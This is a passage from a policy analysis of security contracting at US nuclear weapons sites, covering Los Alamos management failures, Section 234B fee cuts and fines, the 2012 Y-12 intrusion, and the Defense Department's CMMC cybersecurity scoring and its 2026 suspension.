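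The laboratories had done most of what the contracts listed. By June 2002 both had completed their planned changes to project management, and by October both had ten-year plans for repairing their buildings. Work on nuclear safety was slower. Each nuclear facility needed an approved analysis of its hazards, and the laboratories were not due to finish these analyses until mid-2005. Los Alamos had submitted 12 on time, but NNSA found seven of them unsatisfactory.

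Meanwhile, problems had appeared in purchasing and property management, which the contracts had not singled out. In the summer of 2002, allegations emerged that a few Los Alamos employees had misused government purchase cards, and there were doubts about whether the laboratory could keep track of property such as computers. The laboratory then fired two investigators who were working on some of the cases. A later department report called the firings inappropriate. In January 2003, the university installed a new director, and the laboratory began working through more than 600 corrective actions.

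The scandal was smaller than it looked at the time. Pelfrey reports that auditors examined 170,000 transactions and found $3,000 in fraudulent purchases, plus $320,000 in costs that the contract might not allow. The department's April 2003 report warned that the laboratory's controls would not have prevented or detected a far greater loss. Weak property controls are also a security concern, because a laboratory that loses track of its computers may lose track of the information on them.

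The same report partly blamed NNSA for concentrating on the contract's specific performance measures and paying too little attention to whether the laboratory was well run overall. NNSA had not known of the purchasing problems when it extended the contracts, so it had set no special requirements to address those problems. Even after the allegations became public, it did not add measures for business operations until February 2003.

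Naming a problem in the contract did not guarantee a solution either. NNSA knew in 2001 that Livermore's emergency planning fell short of the department's rules, and it required the laboratory to assess its hazards and later to write a plan. Livermore delivered the assessments and a first draft of the plan on time. NNSA approved the assessments, but the draft was so poor that NNSA rated the work marginal. The rating rose to satisfactory the next year, after NNSA made emergency planning one of a few main priorities.

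Managers at Los Alamos counted completed tasks without measuring whether the tasks had worked. In December 2003 the laboratory reported that it had finished 80 percent of its improvements to purchasing. After complaints from vendors and others, NNSA officials sampled the records and found recurring problems. According to a separate review of 32 nuclear safety fixes dating back to 1996, the laboratory had failed to sustain or follow up many of them, and some violations had recurred.

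NNSA objected that GAO had substantially understated the progress. GAO replied that the laboratories had taken many steps but that it was still unclear whether performance had improved.

Livermore had the same operator as Los Alamos and nearly the same contract, but an outside review in June 2003 found no material weaknesses in its business controls. Livermore had run into similar purchasing and property problems in the early 1990s and had improved its systems then. Los Alamos had been shifting money away from administration since 1995 and had dropped some checks on small purchases because it had too few staff to make them. These local decisions seem to explain more of the difference than the wording of the contracts does.

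### Competition and a four-month shutdown

The threat of competition had little effect before 2003. In 1992 the department considered opening the contracts to other bidders, but it dropped the idea after the university's president said that the university would not compete, because it ran the laboratories as a public service.

In April 2003 Spencer Abraham, Richardson's successor, announced that he would open the Los Alamos contract to competition when it expired in 2005. He cited "systemic management failures" in business operations. That December Congress widened the decision by passing a spending law that cut off money for certain laboratory contracts awarded without competition more than 50 years earlier, unless the Secretary announced that he would open them to competition at the end of their terms. Abraham did so in January 2004 for the laboratories that the law specified, including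 Livermore.

In July 2004 an inventory at Los Alamos appeared to show that two classified computer disks were missing. The director, George Nanos, stopped nearly all work at the laboratory. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed. Staff had only entered bar codes for them in the records.

The National Nuclear Security Administration's *FY2005 Annual Performance Appraisal of the University Of California's Management and Operation* (2007) reports that the suspension lasted four months and that NNSA rated the laboratory's operations unsatisfactory for the year. It also describes 2004 as a difficult year for the university's fee. The next year NNSA rated the laboratory's mission work outstanding and its operations satisfactory, and paid the university a fee of about $7.5 million.

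It is unclear what the episode shows about security. No secrets were lost, but the laboratory could not show this quickly because its records were wrong. Under the relaxed rules of the 1990s, perhaps nobody would have noticed the discrepancy. After the hard drives went missing, Browne had promised "cradle to grave" tracking of the most sensitive portable media. If that tracking exposed the error, one of the most embarrassing incidents of the period was partly a result of closer checking.

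Under NNSA's new terms, every bidder for the Los Alamos contract had to create a separate company whose only purpose was to run the laboratory. The university formed Los Alamos National Security, or LANS, with Bechtel, a large engineering firm, and with BWX Technologies and Washington Group International. The university brought in these companies for their experience in security, safety, nuclear facilities and business services. LANS won the contract in December 2005, ahead of a team that included Lockheed Martin and the University of Texas, and took over on 1 June 2006.

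*An Introductory Guide to UC's Ties to LANS LLC and LLNS LLC* (Eklund and Oakley, 2007) describes how the partners divided control. The university and Bechtel each appointed three members of the committee that made the decisions, although one of Bechtel's three had to come from the smaller partners. The university's chair could break most ties. The university nominated the laboratory director, and Bechtel nominated the deputy. Bechtel's vice chair, or someone the vice chair appointed, headed the committee on safeguards and security. But most employees at both laboratories had previously worked for the university, so the competition changed who supervised Los Alamos far more than it changed who worked there.

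### Files on a thumb drive

In October 2006, four months after the handover, a subcontractor's employee used a thumb drive to take classified material home from Los Alamos so she could catch up on work. She had been trained in the rules for handling it. She pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in May 2007. After the incident, LANS sealed the USB ports on computers in its vault-type classified rooms, began reducing the number of rooms that held classified information, and searched staff.

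In July 2007, the Energy Department announced plans to fine the university $3 million and LANS $300,000, according to the UC Regents' *Committee on Oversight of the Department of Energy Laboratories* (2007). These would be the first fines under a recent law on security violations by the department's contractors. The university no longer managed the laboratory when the files went missing, but the department concluded that violations had occurred under the university's management before June 2006.

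The proposed fine equaled about 40 percent of what the university earned from Los Alamos in 2005. The university planned to pay any fine from a reserve of about $10 million it had built up from laboratory fees since 1992. In effect, it would have returned some of the money the government had paid it for good performance.

At the same meeting, a member of the university's board asked who would be blamed if it happened again. Another member answered that LANS would be responsible and that the company's structure protected the university. But LANS had almost no assets of its own, and NNSA had required its parent organisations to sign performance guarantees. The university's general counsel acknowledged that the university could owe money if the company ran out.

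The LANS contract could have lasted 20 years if the company had performed well enough, but it ended after about 12. The company stopped earning extensions after a series of safety failures. The best known was in 2014, when a drum of radioactive waste packed at Los Alamos burst at an underground repository. NNSA held another competition, which Triad won in 2018. The university is also a member of Triad, so it has helped run Los Alamos continuously since 1943.

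### Was the contract to blame?

There is a fairly strong case that the 2001 contracts did not fix security at the laboratories. NNSA passed the laboratories on security in 2001 and ended Appendix O a year later because they had met all of its requirements. But it rated operations at Los Alamos unsatisfactory in 2004, and the department traced the 2006 breach partly to violations under the university's management. The open USB ports are especially hard to excuse because Browne had promised in 2000 to limit the amount of classified information on portable media. Six years later, an employee could still copy files onto a thumb drive in a classified area.

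The university's defenders can reply that two years was too short, but the government had been trying to improve the laboratories through their contracts since at least 1992. NNSA gave its first passing grade after nine months, when the outside experts had hardly begun, and GAO accepted that changing how the laboratory worked would take much longer. The department's April 2003 report blamed a culture at Los Alamos that "exalted science and devalued business practices", which appointing a vice president would not change. But the government had already tied the fee to performance in 1992, and in 1997 it added a clause that let it terminate the Los Alamos contract if the university did not improve in areas including worker safety and environmental protection. The department later decided that Los Alamos had improved enough for the contract to continue, but the plutonium accident followed in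 March 2000.

Others put more of the blame on the government. It had relaxed the rules on tracking classified material, left the directors' request unanswered, and given Los Alamos its top security rating only months before the hard drives vanished. The laboratories also had no separate security budget, so they had to find money for new requirements elsewhere. Linton Brooks, the senior department official who reviewed the business scandal, told the university's board in May 2003 that the department and the university shared responsibility for the failings. Better drafting could not have solved this, because the contracts imposed new duties on the university but left the government responsible for the quality of its own rules and inspections.

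Federal failings explain the loss of the hard drives better than they explain the theft of files in 2006, when an employee broke a rule she had been taught. They also explain why the passing grades were such a poor guide to security. NNSA did change some of its own oversight in these years, moving staff from distant offices to the laboratories and making the manager at each site the contracting officer. But about 200 federal employees were overseeing more than 16,000 university staff, and they had mostly been checking the items in the contract.

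The contracts got the university to supervise the laboratories more closely and to bring in outside help, but there is little sign that they made security at Los Alamos reliable. It is unknown how much they improved security, because the main measure from before the reform was the department's security rating, which was at its highest when the hard drives disappeared.

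## Do fee cuts, fines and replacing the operator work?

The Energy Department was using a fairly new power when it proposed its $3 million fine against the University of California in 2007. Congress authorised such fines in October 1999, seven months after the Wen Ho Lee case became public, by adding section 234B to the Atomic Energy Act. The department did not issue rules for imposing them until 2005.

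Section 234B, part of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, created two financial penalties. The department may fine a contractor or subcontractor up to $100,000, before adjustment for inflation, for each violation of its rules on protecting classified or sensitive information. The contractor is liable even if an employee committed the violation. The department must also write a fee cut for violations into every contract. Congress told it to define several degrees of violation and set the percentage cut for each.

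### How the fee clause works

The department proposed the fee clause in February 2001 and issued it in December 2003, after contractors and others objected to the draft. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2003), it lowered the maximum cut from 50 to 25 percent of the fee for a second-degree failure, and from 25 to 10 percent for a third-degree one. It also required contracting officers to consider mitigating factors, which the draft had made optional, and clarified that an incident justifies a cut only if the contractor also broke a term of the contract.

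The clause is number 970.5215-3 in the department's purchasing rules. The table compares the August 2009 version, *Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2009), with the current version from December 2024, *Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2024).

| Degree of failure | Examples | Share of fee, 2009 | Share of fee, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Losing Top Secret information or putting it at risk; failing to report such a loss promptly | 26–100% | 26–100% |
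| Second | Losing Secret information or putting it at risk; failing to report the loss of other classified information promptly | 11–25% | 11–26% |
| Third | Losing Confidential information or putting it at risk; leaving known weaknesses uncorrected; a series of minor lapses | Up to 10% | Up to 11% |

To apply the clause, officials first decide how much fee the operator has earned over the year. The contracting officer then decides whether a security failure breached the contract, assigns it a degree based on the likely damage to national security, and chooses a percentage from the range. When choosing the percentage, the officer must consider how much control the operator had over the failure, what the operator had done to prevent it, whether the operator found the problem itself, and how good its security is overall.

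The government can cut the fee without the operator's agreement. If it has already paid the amount cut, the operator must return it. But total cuts for a period cannot exceed the fee earned in that period, so an operator can lose its whole fee and still have its allowable costs reimbursed.

The new ranges meet at 11 and 26 percent, whereas the old ones left small gaps. The 2024 text also states that the percentages apply to each failure, so two failures in one year can lead to two cuts. The 2009 text let the officer go below the applicable range if there were mitigating factors. The 2024 text still lets mitigating factors reduce a cut, but doesn't specify whether a first-degree cut can fall below 26 percent.

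All the security examples in both versions concern classified information. If an intruder reached a uranium store without putting any secrets at risk, the incident would not fit these examples well, and the government would probably have to rely on the operator's annual performance rating, which covers physical security along with the rest of its work.

### Fines for mishandling classified information

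The rules on fines are in part 824 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In July 2026 the online edition, eCFR's *Procedural Rules for the Assessment of Civil Penalties for Classified Information Security* (2005), listed a maximum fine of $187,668 per violation. Each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation.

The department sorts violations into three levels of severity. The base fine is the full maximum for Level I, which involves actual or highly likely harm to national security. It is half the maximum for Level II, which involves a significant lack of care, and a tenth for Level III. The department can cut the base fine by up to half if the contractor found the violation and reported it promptly. It can also raise or lower the fine by up to half of the base amount, depending on how well the contractor fixed the problem. Together, the two reductions can bring the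 fine to zero.

The department starts a case by sending the contractor a preliminary notice that lists the alleged violations and the proposed fine. The contractor has 30 days to reply. If the department issues a final notice, the contractor can either ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, where the department has to prove the violation, or have a federal court decide the case. For the weapons sites, the head of NNSA signs the notices.

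Lack of money does not excuse a violation. A contractor that can't afford to comply is supposed to request an exemption or, failing that, work with the department to change or stop the activity. It has a better defence if a federal official told it in writing to do what it did. The department cannot fine individual employees under these rules, and it does not intend fines to put a contractor out of business. Its policy is to terminate the contract if it wants to remove a contractor.

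The department cannot fine a nonprofit operator more in a fiscal year than the fees it paid that operator in the same year. The law originally gave this protection to named institutions, including the University of California. In 2005 Congress replaced the names with a general definition of a nonprofit, under which none of the operator's net earnings may go to a private individual or a for-profit company. LANS, which included Bechtel, presumably would not have qualified, while Triad presumably does because its owners are all nonprofit or public.

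### A worked example

Suppose an invented company, Copper Basin, runs a weapons laboratory at a cost of $2 billion a year. Officials rate its work and decide it has earned a $36 million fee. During the year, an engineer copies Secret weapons data onto a portable drive and takes the drive home. The company discovers this a week later, reports it the same day and recovers the drive.

Because the data are Secret, the contracting officer treats the breach as a second-degree failure, which allows a fee cut of 11 to 26 percent, or $3.96 million to $9.36 million. The officer would have cut 20 percent, or $7.2 million, but chooses 12 percent, or $4.32 million, because the company found and reported the breach itself.

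The department also finds two Level II violations, one for poor control of portable drives and one for careless self-assessments. Each carries a base fine of $93,834. After the full discount for reporting, and with no adjustment for corrective action, Copper Basin owes $93,834 in total.

The breach therefore costs the company about $4.4 million, of which the fine is only about 2 percent. The total is roughly an eighth of the company's fee, but less than 0.25 percent of what the government spends on the laboratory.

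If the data had been Top Secret, the fee cut could have ranged from $9.36 million to the whole $36 million. If the company had concealed a Level I violation for 30 days, the department could have fined it up to $5.6 million for that violation alone. If Copper Basin were a nonprofit, the cap on fines would matter only if it had lost most of its fee. On a literal reading, the department could not fine a nonprofit in a year when the nonprofit received no fee.

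### Three protesters reach the uranium store

Y-12, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. Its planned security spending for fiscal year 2012 was about $150 million, and it was widely thought to be one of the most secure sites in the country. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists cut through three fences and reached the wall of the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility. Oak Ridge Today (2012) named them as Michael Walli, Greg Boertje-Obed and Megan Rice, who was an 82-year-old nun.

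The protesters set off several alarms. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how the guards responded. One guard checked the fences from inside the building, using a camera that could turn and zoom. Policy required a fixed camera, since an intruder can watch a moving one and avoid it. This camera did pick up the protesters as they broke in, but the guard didn't notice them on the screen. Another guard silenced an alarm without looking outside.

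At the building, the protesters hung banners, spray-painted messages and banged on the wall with a hammer, according to the Times Free Press' *Inspector issues scathing report on Y-12*. The guards inside assumed maintenance workers were making the noise. They told investigators that workers often turned up at night without warning, although site managers said such work needed approval.

The first guard sent to investigate arrived by car and stayed in it briefly to take a phone call from a supervisor. He told investigators he did not notice the protesters until they walked up to him and surrendered. He did not draw his weapon, and he let them wander around and take things out of their backpacks. A supervisor then arrived and took control.

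### Broken cameras and good ratings

A fixed camera covering the place where the protesters got in had been out of service for about six months. Y-12 did not rank its cameras as critical equipment, so repairs could wait. Pantex, the Texas plant where NNSA assembles and dismantles warheads, ranked its cameras as critical. The Energy Department required sites to begin critical repairs within 24 hours, but NNSA's own policy set no time limit. A senior contractor official at Y-12 said critical repairs had to be done within five to ten days, then conceded that this was only a goal.

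When testing the equipment, staff also checked only that each device was sending a signal, so they missed a broken feature that would probably have revealed the protesters as soon as they entered the security zone. Nobody knew how long the feature had been broken.

Responsibility for security was split between two companies. B&W Y-12, owned by Babcock & Wilcox and Bechtel, ran the site and maintained the cameras and alarms. WSI-Oak Ridge supplied the guards under a separate contract with NNSA. When B&W Y-12 installed new security equipment in an $85 million upgrade, WSI-Oak Ridge raised many concerns and sometimes recommended delay. A joint working group identified several issues it considered significant, but B&W Y-12's project manager put many of them off as later enhancements. He could not tell investigators how many had been dealt with by the time of the break-in.

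Federal officials knew the repair backlog was growing. They and the contractors received a daily list of faulty equipment, but nobody assessed the faults' combined effect on security. Some officials said the contractor assurance system no longer allowed them to intervene if the contractor had identified the faults and arranged a substitute, such as sending a guard to look whenever an alarm went off. One said he had been told to evaluate only whether contractors accomplished the mission, not how they did their work.

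The contractors also blamed tight federal budgets. NNSA had dropped plans for an extra barrier around the building, although officials disagreed about whether cost was the reason. In December 2011 the agency told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget. In response, the guard company ended nightly patrols inside the site and reduced the number of roving patrols.

Despite all this, Y-12 had high security ratings. NNSA based them on quarterly reports from its site office, which relied on the contractors' self-assessments. An independent review in May 2012 also found that intruders would very probably be detected, but it examined only the alarm system. The operator's fee depended partly on NNSA's ratings, so the broken camera probably cost B&W Y-12 nothing before July.

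### What the contractors lost

NNSA temporarily suspended nuclear operations at Y-12 and gave B&W Y-12 30 days to explain why it should keep its contract. Within about a month, NNSA had also put the guard contract under B&W Y-12, so that one company was responsible for both the guards and the equipment.

The department then sent inspectors to test the guards. The day before a written test, an inspector found a copy in the patrol vehicle of the guard company official escorting him. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) confirmed that the test and its answers had leaked, and the inspectors had to rewrite the test. The same office had already found in 2004 that guards at Y-12 saw computer simulations of an exercise in advance, and it had received reports of similar improprieties at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s.

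B&W Y-12 ended WSI's contract that autumn and employed the guards directly. NNSA cut B&W Y-12's fee for the year by about $12 million but let the company keep its contract. The first guard on the scene lost his job. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, defended him in *Guard Scapegoated in Y-12 Security Debacle* as the one guard who had done his job. The Office of Inspector General gave a much less favorable account of his conduct, but the managers who had left the camera broken were arguably more to blame.

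Y-12 got a new operator, though the break-in was not the original reason. NNSA had begun a competition in 2011 for a single contract to run both Y-12 and Pantex. In January 2013 it chose Consolidated Nuclear Security, a company led by Bechtel, over a team that included Babcock & Wilcox. The losing bidders protested, and the new operator did not take over until July 2014, almost two years after the break-in.

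The evidence on whether security improved is mixed. Y-12 repaired the broken camera and began adding barriers within weeks, but another repaired camera failed again within days. POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* quotes a later inspector general's finding that the site had spent more than $50 million on its security systems without the comprehensive plan NNSA required for integrating them. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2014) reported that NNSA still had no clear plan for its security programme, and that some NNSA officials described the period since the break-in as "chaotic" or "dysfunctional".

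### Penalties since 2022

Recent penalties have been much smaller than the Y-12 fee cut. In December 2022 the National Nuclear Security Administration proposed fining the operator of Sandia $205,000 for three Level II violations. Its *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2022) cited weak self-assessments, inadequate inquiries into security incidents and a failure to protect classified information. The proposed fine was about 0.4 percent of the maximum annual fee at Los Alamos.

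In fiscal year 2025 the Department of Energy closed four information security cases without issuing a notice of violation. Its *Fiscal Year 2025 Year-End Report* (2025) lists warning letters to the operators of Los Alamos and Livermore over prohibited articles in security areas, and settlements with Sandia's operator over a prohibited device and with the operator of NNSA's Kansas City plant over an unauthorised disclosure of classified information. A settlement can require the contractor to pay money, although it is not formally a fine, and it usually requires specific repairs.

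The Department of Energy's *Enforcement Letter, Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC* (2025) shows how much the department may tolerate before imposing a penalty. Over three years, people had repeatedly brought phones, smart televisions with Bluetooth, and laptops with cameras and microphones into security areas. The department concluded that the operator lacked adequate procedures to detect and deter this, but it did not propose a fine.

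Two other cases may still lead to penalties. In September 2025 the Department of Energy opened an investigation into the operator of the Nevada test site over classified work on unapproved computers at a laboratory in Santa Barbara (*Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC*, 2025). In July 2026 it opened another into the new operator of Pantex over poor protection of a classified desktop computer (*Notice of Intent to Investigate, PanTeXas Deterrence, LLC*, 2026).

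The year-end report describes one recent fee cut, but it was for safety. NNSA's Nevada office took $160,000 from the operator's fee after falling rock and soil injured four miners, and NNSA then waived the fine for the same events. For worker safety violations, the law requires the department to choose between a fine and a fee cut. Section 234B does not require that choice for security violations, so the department can impose both penalties or just one.

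### Does putting the fee at risk improve security?

There is little direct evidence on whether fee cuts, fines or replacing the operator work. A good test would compare similar sites with different amounts of fee at risk, using a measure of security that did not depend on the contractors' own reports. Y-12 isn't a good test because the fee cut there coincided with new equipment, closer federal attention and a change in who managed the guards.

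The most favourable evidence comes from the Kansas City plant, which makes non-nuclear parts for weapons. In a 2014 GAO report, officials credited reforms there, including clearer incentives for the contractor, with several benefits. But these officials were involved in the reforms, and they had also simplified the requirements and changed federal oversight. Their account is also little evidence of any effect on security.

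Incentives can also fail because nobody checks the work properly. In 2006 the inspector general found that Y-12's operator had received $525,000 for completing three security upgrades, although it had finished two of them late. The high ratings before the break-in were a more serious example of this.

In its assessment for fiscal year 2025, more than 20 years after it introduced the fee clause, the department found that its sites generally protected nuclear material properly but still did not consistently fix security weaknesses well enough to stop them from coming back. Penalties may have prevented worse failures, which would be hard to see in such reports, but they clearly haven't made operators reliable at correcting their own problems.

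### Are the sums too small?

Critics can point out that the fee is still small compared with the cost of running a site, as it was in 2003. Triad's maximum fee is about 2.3 percent of its estimated costs for the year.

The fee is all that the operator's owners can hope to keep, because the reimbursements go on salaries, equipment and suppliers. If a company like Bechtel loses a quarter of its fee, it loses at least a quarter of its profit from the site. The fee has also grown since 2003, when the total fee at Los Alamos and Livermore, guaranteed and at risk, was about 0.55 percent of their budgets.

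This reply is fairly convincing for companies with shareholders. It is less convincing for Triad, whose owners run Los Alamos partly for its scientific value and as a public service. It is even less convincing for fines, because a fine the size of Sandia's would barely affect any large operator.

The likelihood of a penalty probably matters more than its size. GAO's 2026 audit found little evidence of fee cuts for weak assurance systems. At Y-12, the large fee cut came only after the protesters had exposed the problem. An operator also earns its fee by meeting production targets, and the government's budget has to cover both production and repairs. If a broken camera almost never affects the fee and a missed delivery usually does, the operator has a financial reason to delay repairing the camera.

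### Do penalties discourage reporting?

An operator that loses money whenever it reports a breach may prefer not to report them. The department has tried to prevent this by offering discounts for reporting and treating a failure to report as a separate offence.

In the Copper Basin example, the company lost $4.32 million of its fee after reporting the stolen data. If it had kept quiet and the department had found out anyway, the contracting officer might have taken 20 percent for the breach and another 20 percent for the failure to report it, or $14.4 million in all. On these figures, and ignoring fines, concealment would save money on average only if the chance of being caught were below 30 percent. Daily fines and the risk of criminal charges for the managers involved would lower that threshold.

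But the figures depend on a believable threat of discovery. If inspectors see only what the operator sends them, the chance of being caught could easily be below 30 percent. The discounts also go to the company, while the employee who made the mistake may still lose a clearance or a job. At Los Alamos in 2000, staff waited three weeks to tell the director about the missing hard drives, and fear of fines can't explain the delay because the department could not yet fine the university for a security violation.

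If leniency usually lets a contractor avoid a fine by reporting a violation and promising repairs, the contractor has less reason to prevent violations. Y-12 also shows that reporting isn't enough by itself. The broken equipment, including the camera, was on a list that both the contractors and federal officials received every day, but there was no deadline for fixing it and no official who would enforce one.

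### Who else could run the site?

The government finds bidders for its weapons sites, but the same organisations keep reappearing. Bechtel owned part of the company that ran Y-12 during the break-in, led the company that replaced it, and was a partner in LANS at Los Alamos. Babcock & Wilcox lost Y-12 in 2014, but its successor, BWX Technologies, belongs to the group that took over Pantex in 2024. The Texas A&M University System is a member of both that group and Triad.

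A new operator can still make a difference with the same owners and most of the same staff, because it brings in new senior managers and the competition lets the government rewrite the contract. Putting the guards and the equipment at Y-12 under one company was a sensible correction, but NNSA had done that before the new operator arrived. A firm that loses a site also loses years of future fees, which are worth far more than any fine.

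Replacing the operator is slow, and the new operator inherits the site's existing problems. It can't restore a barrier that NNSA declines to pay for, or make federal officials act on a list of broken cameras. The handover may also distract managers. Replacement is therefore a poor response to a single breach, but a more reasonable one to years of failure.

The government can sometimes replace part of an operation more quickly. NNSA moved the guard contract at Y-12 in about a month, and the guard company was gone by the end of the year. NNSA could act this fast because another contractor, B&W Y-12, was already on the site and could take on the same guards. Unfortunately, B&W Y-12 had been responsible for the broken camera.

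## Who should check that a contractor complies?

Before the break-in at Y-12, federal officials relied largely on the contractors' own assurances that the site was secure. They could have made more use of government inspectors, or required the contractors to hire an outside firm to check, much as companies hire auditors to check their accounts. Contractors, government inspectors and outside firms each miss different problems.

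### Checking a nuclear site

The contractor's staff see the most because they are on the site every day, and they can report a fault within minutes of noticing it. A contractor assurance system relies on that knowledge. Staff report problems, managers rank them by seriousness, and officials in the Energy Department's field office read the results and check a sample of the work themselves.

The department gets a lot of checking this way with few federal staff, although it still reimburses most of the cost. But the managers who rank a problem also face the consequences of ranking it as serious, which are extra work, delay and perhaps a smaller fee. If managers press staff to rate problems as minor, as they did at Los Alamos, a federal official who only reads the reports will see a short list of small problems and may conclude that the site is doing well.

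The department's independent assessment office doesn't run any sites and has no production targets. Its inspectors read records, interview staff and run tests, such as carrying a forbidden item to a checkpoint or tripping an alarm and timing the response. In the largest exercises, mock attackers with laser-equipped weapons try to reach the nuclear material while a separate shift of guards protects the real site. These exercises take months to prepare, so a site can have only a few. The contractor usually knows roughly when the inspectors are coming, and at Y-12 the guards' side got hold of a test in advance. Inspection visits are also short, and new faults can appear soon after the inspectors leave.

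Inspectors can learn more from a visit if they also use it to test the contractor's assurance system, by comparing the faults they find with those the contractor has already recorded. If the contractor missed many of them or ranked them as trivial, its records are probably also wrong about places the inspectors didn't see. Inspectors would also need to ask how long each repair had been waiting, because a fault can be on the contractor's list and still not be fixed, as with the broken camera at Y-12.

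The Defense Department can't supervise its suppliers this closely. It estimates that 220,000 to 300,000 companies do defence work (Poireault, 2026, *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*). Most of them work in their own buildings, with no federal official on site.

### The duty to protect defence information

The main cybersecurity clause in defence contracts is DFARS 252.204-7012. It requires a contractor to provide "adequate security" on its systems that hold controlled unclassified information. At a minimum, those systems must meet NIST SP 800-171, a standard that also appears in the Los Alamos contract. The contractor must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours, keep images of the affected systems for 90 days, and include the clause in subcontracts that involve the protected information.

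Revision 2 of the standard contains 110 requirements in 14 groups. Many are technical, such as encrypting files and recording who logs in. Others concern people and buildings, such as training staff and escorting visitors. Defence officials now specify Revision 2 by name, which avoids the kind of confusion over versions that arose at Los Alamos.

Contractors had to implement the standard by the end of 2017, but for several years the department had little evidence beyond their agreement to the clause that they had done so. In September 2020 it issued an interim rule on assessing them (Department of Defense, 2025). Companies then had to calculate a score and post it in the Supplier Performance Risk System, a database that contracting officers consult before they award a contract.

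### How a company scores itself

The score starts at 110, and the company subtracts points for every requirement it has not met. It subtracts up to five points for failing any of 44 requirements, three for any of another 14, and one for any of another 51. The remaining requirement, a written security plan, carries no points because a company can't calculate a score without one. A company that met only that requirement would score minus 203.

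The company usually gets no credit for partly meeting a requirement, so applying a rule to nine computers out of ten counts as not meeting it. The exceptions are encryption and multi-factor authentication (logging in with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code).

Suppose a machine shop that makes aircraft parts has a security plan and meets all but four of the other requirements.

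| Gap | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Administrators and remote users log in with a password and a code, but office staff use only a password | 3 |
| The shop encrypts its drawings with software that lacks federal validation | 3 |
| Nobody scans the network for known weaknesses | 5 |
| Computers do not lock when staff leave them idle | 1 |
| **Total** | **12** |

The machine shop scores 98. Under CMMC, the certification programme, a company that scores at least 88 can receive a conditional status and has 180 days to close its remaining gaps. But it can postpone only closing the encryption gap and meeting certain minor requirements, most worth one point. The shop would not qualify until it started scanning its network and gave the office staff a second login step. A company with a lower score could qualify if all its gaps were minor.

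An owner can easily get the score wrong without lying. The machine shop's owner may assume that the firm's IT supplier runs the scans, and may count the login requirement as met because the administrators use codes. The shop would then report 106. An inspector who asked to see last month's scan would quickly find the error.

The company also decides which computers the assessment covers. If a designer sends drawings to a home laptop and nobody in the office knows, the laptop will not affect the score.

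### What happened when the government looked

The Defense Contract Management Agency, which supervises defence contracts, has a small assessment centre that can recheck a contractor's score. In a "medium" assessment, its staff review the contractor's documents. In a "high" assessment, they also interview employees and test whether the controls work. *CMMC Phase 2 Pause*, published by Kiteworks, which sells compliance software, states that the government's result takes precedence over the contractor's own. The contractor has 14 business days to dispute the findings before the department posts the new score.

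Government checks have found serious gaps. In 2019, before companies had to post scores, the department's inspector general audited a small group of contractors and found that they did not consistently use multi-factor authentication, enforce strong passwords or fix known weaknesses. More recently, a company called Logzone reported a nearly perfect score that a department audit found to be highly inaccurate. The company paid about $500,000 in June 2026 to settle the resulting allegations, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026).

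Such cases reveal little about how common inflated scores are, because auditors and investigators don't choose companies at random. Poireault cites a suggestive survey by CyberSheath, which reported in October 2025 that only 1 percent of defence contractors felt fully prepared for an outside assessment of the 110 requirements, almost eight years after the deadline for meeting them. CyberSheath sells compliance services, and a company can be reasonably secure without the paperwork that an assessor wants. Still, if most suppliers had been doing what their contracts required, far more should have felt ready.

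### CMMC's three levels

The Defense Department set up CMMC in 2020 and later simplified it to three levels.

| Level | Information covered | Requirements | Planned checker | Checker during the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information that is not public | 15 basic controls | The company, every year | The company, every year |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 | For most contracts, an outside assessor every three years | The company, every three years |
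| 3 | The most sensitive CUI | The 110, plus extra controls against advanced attackers | The government's assessment centre | None, because programme offices may not require this level |

Two clauses apply the levels to contracts. The first, 252.204-7025, goes in the solicitation and specifies the level bidders need. A bidder without a current status at that level cannot win the contract. The second, 252.204-7021, goes in the contract itself and requires the winner to keep its status throughout the contract, have a senior official affirm each year that the company still complies, and require an appropriate level from subcontractors that handle the information.

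The clauses took effect on 10 November 2025, when the first of four annual phases began. Phase 1 relied mainly on self-assessments. Phase 2 would have begun on 10 November 2026 and brought in the outside assessors, whom roughly 80,000 companies were expected to need. Level 3 assessments would have followed in November 2027. By November 2028, every contract that involved the relevant information would have included a CMMC requirement.

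An outside assessor is a private firm that the contractor chooses and pays, and that is accredited by a nonprofit, the Cyber AB. Assessors examine documents, interview staff and watch the controls in operation, so they would probably have noticed that the machine shop never scanned its network.

### The Pentagon suspends Phase 2

The department suspended Phase 2 on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due, and appointed a task force to review the whole programme within 60 days. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and a severe shortage of assessors for driving small companies away from defence work, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms* (2026).

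The Department of War, as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, then changed its instructions to contracting officers. Its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), issued in July, told them to remove or revise CMMC requirements in new and existing contracts. John Tenaglia, a procurement official, directed them in a further memo on 3 September to remove all requirements for third-party assessment. Washington Technology describes the memo as the step that made the suspension binding, though the July document was already an order to contracting officers. The memo wrote the suspension into the text of the DFARS, which makes it harder to reverse.

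The suspension also halted Level 3 assessments, which government staff would have done. National Law Review's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II Implementation and Seeks Industry Input* (2026) lists both Level 2 and Level 3 assessments among those that programme offices may no longer require. The shortage of private assessors explains the pause at Level 2 better than the pause at Level 3.

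Clause 7012 remains in force, so companies must still meet the 110 requirements, post their scores and affirm every year that they comply. The Department of War has also kept its power to carry out medium and high assessments, and it promises "select government-led assessments" in the meantime. Contracting officers must still confirm that a company's status is current before they award or extend a contract with a CMMC requirement.

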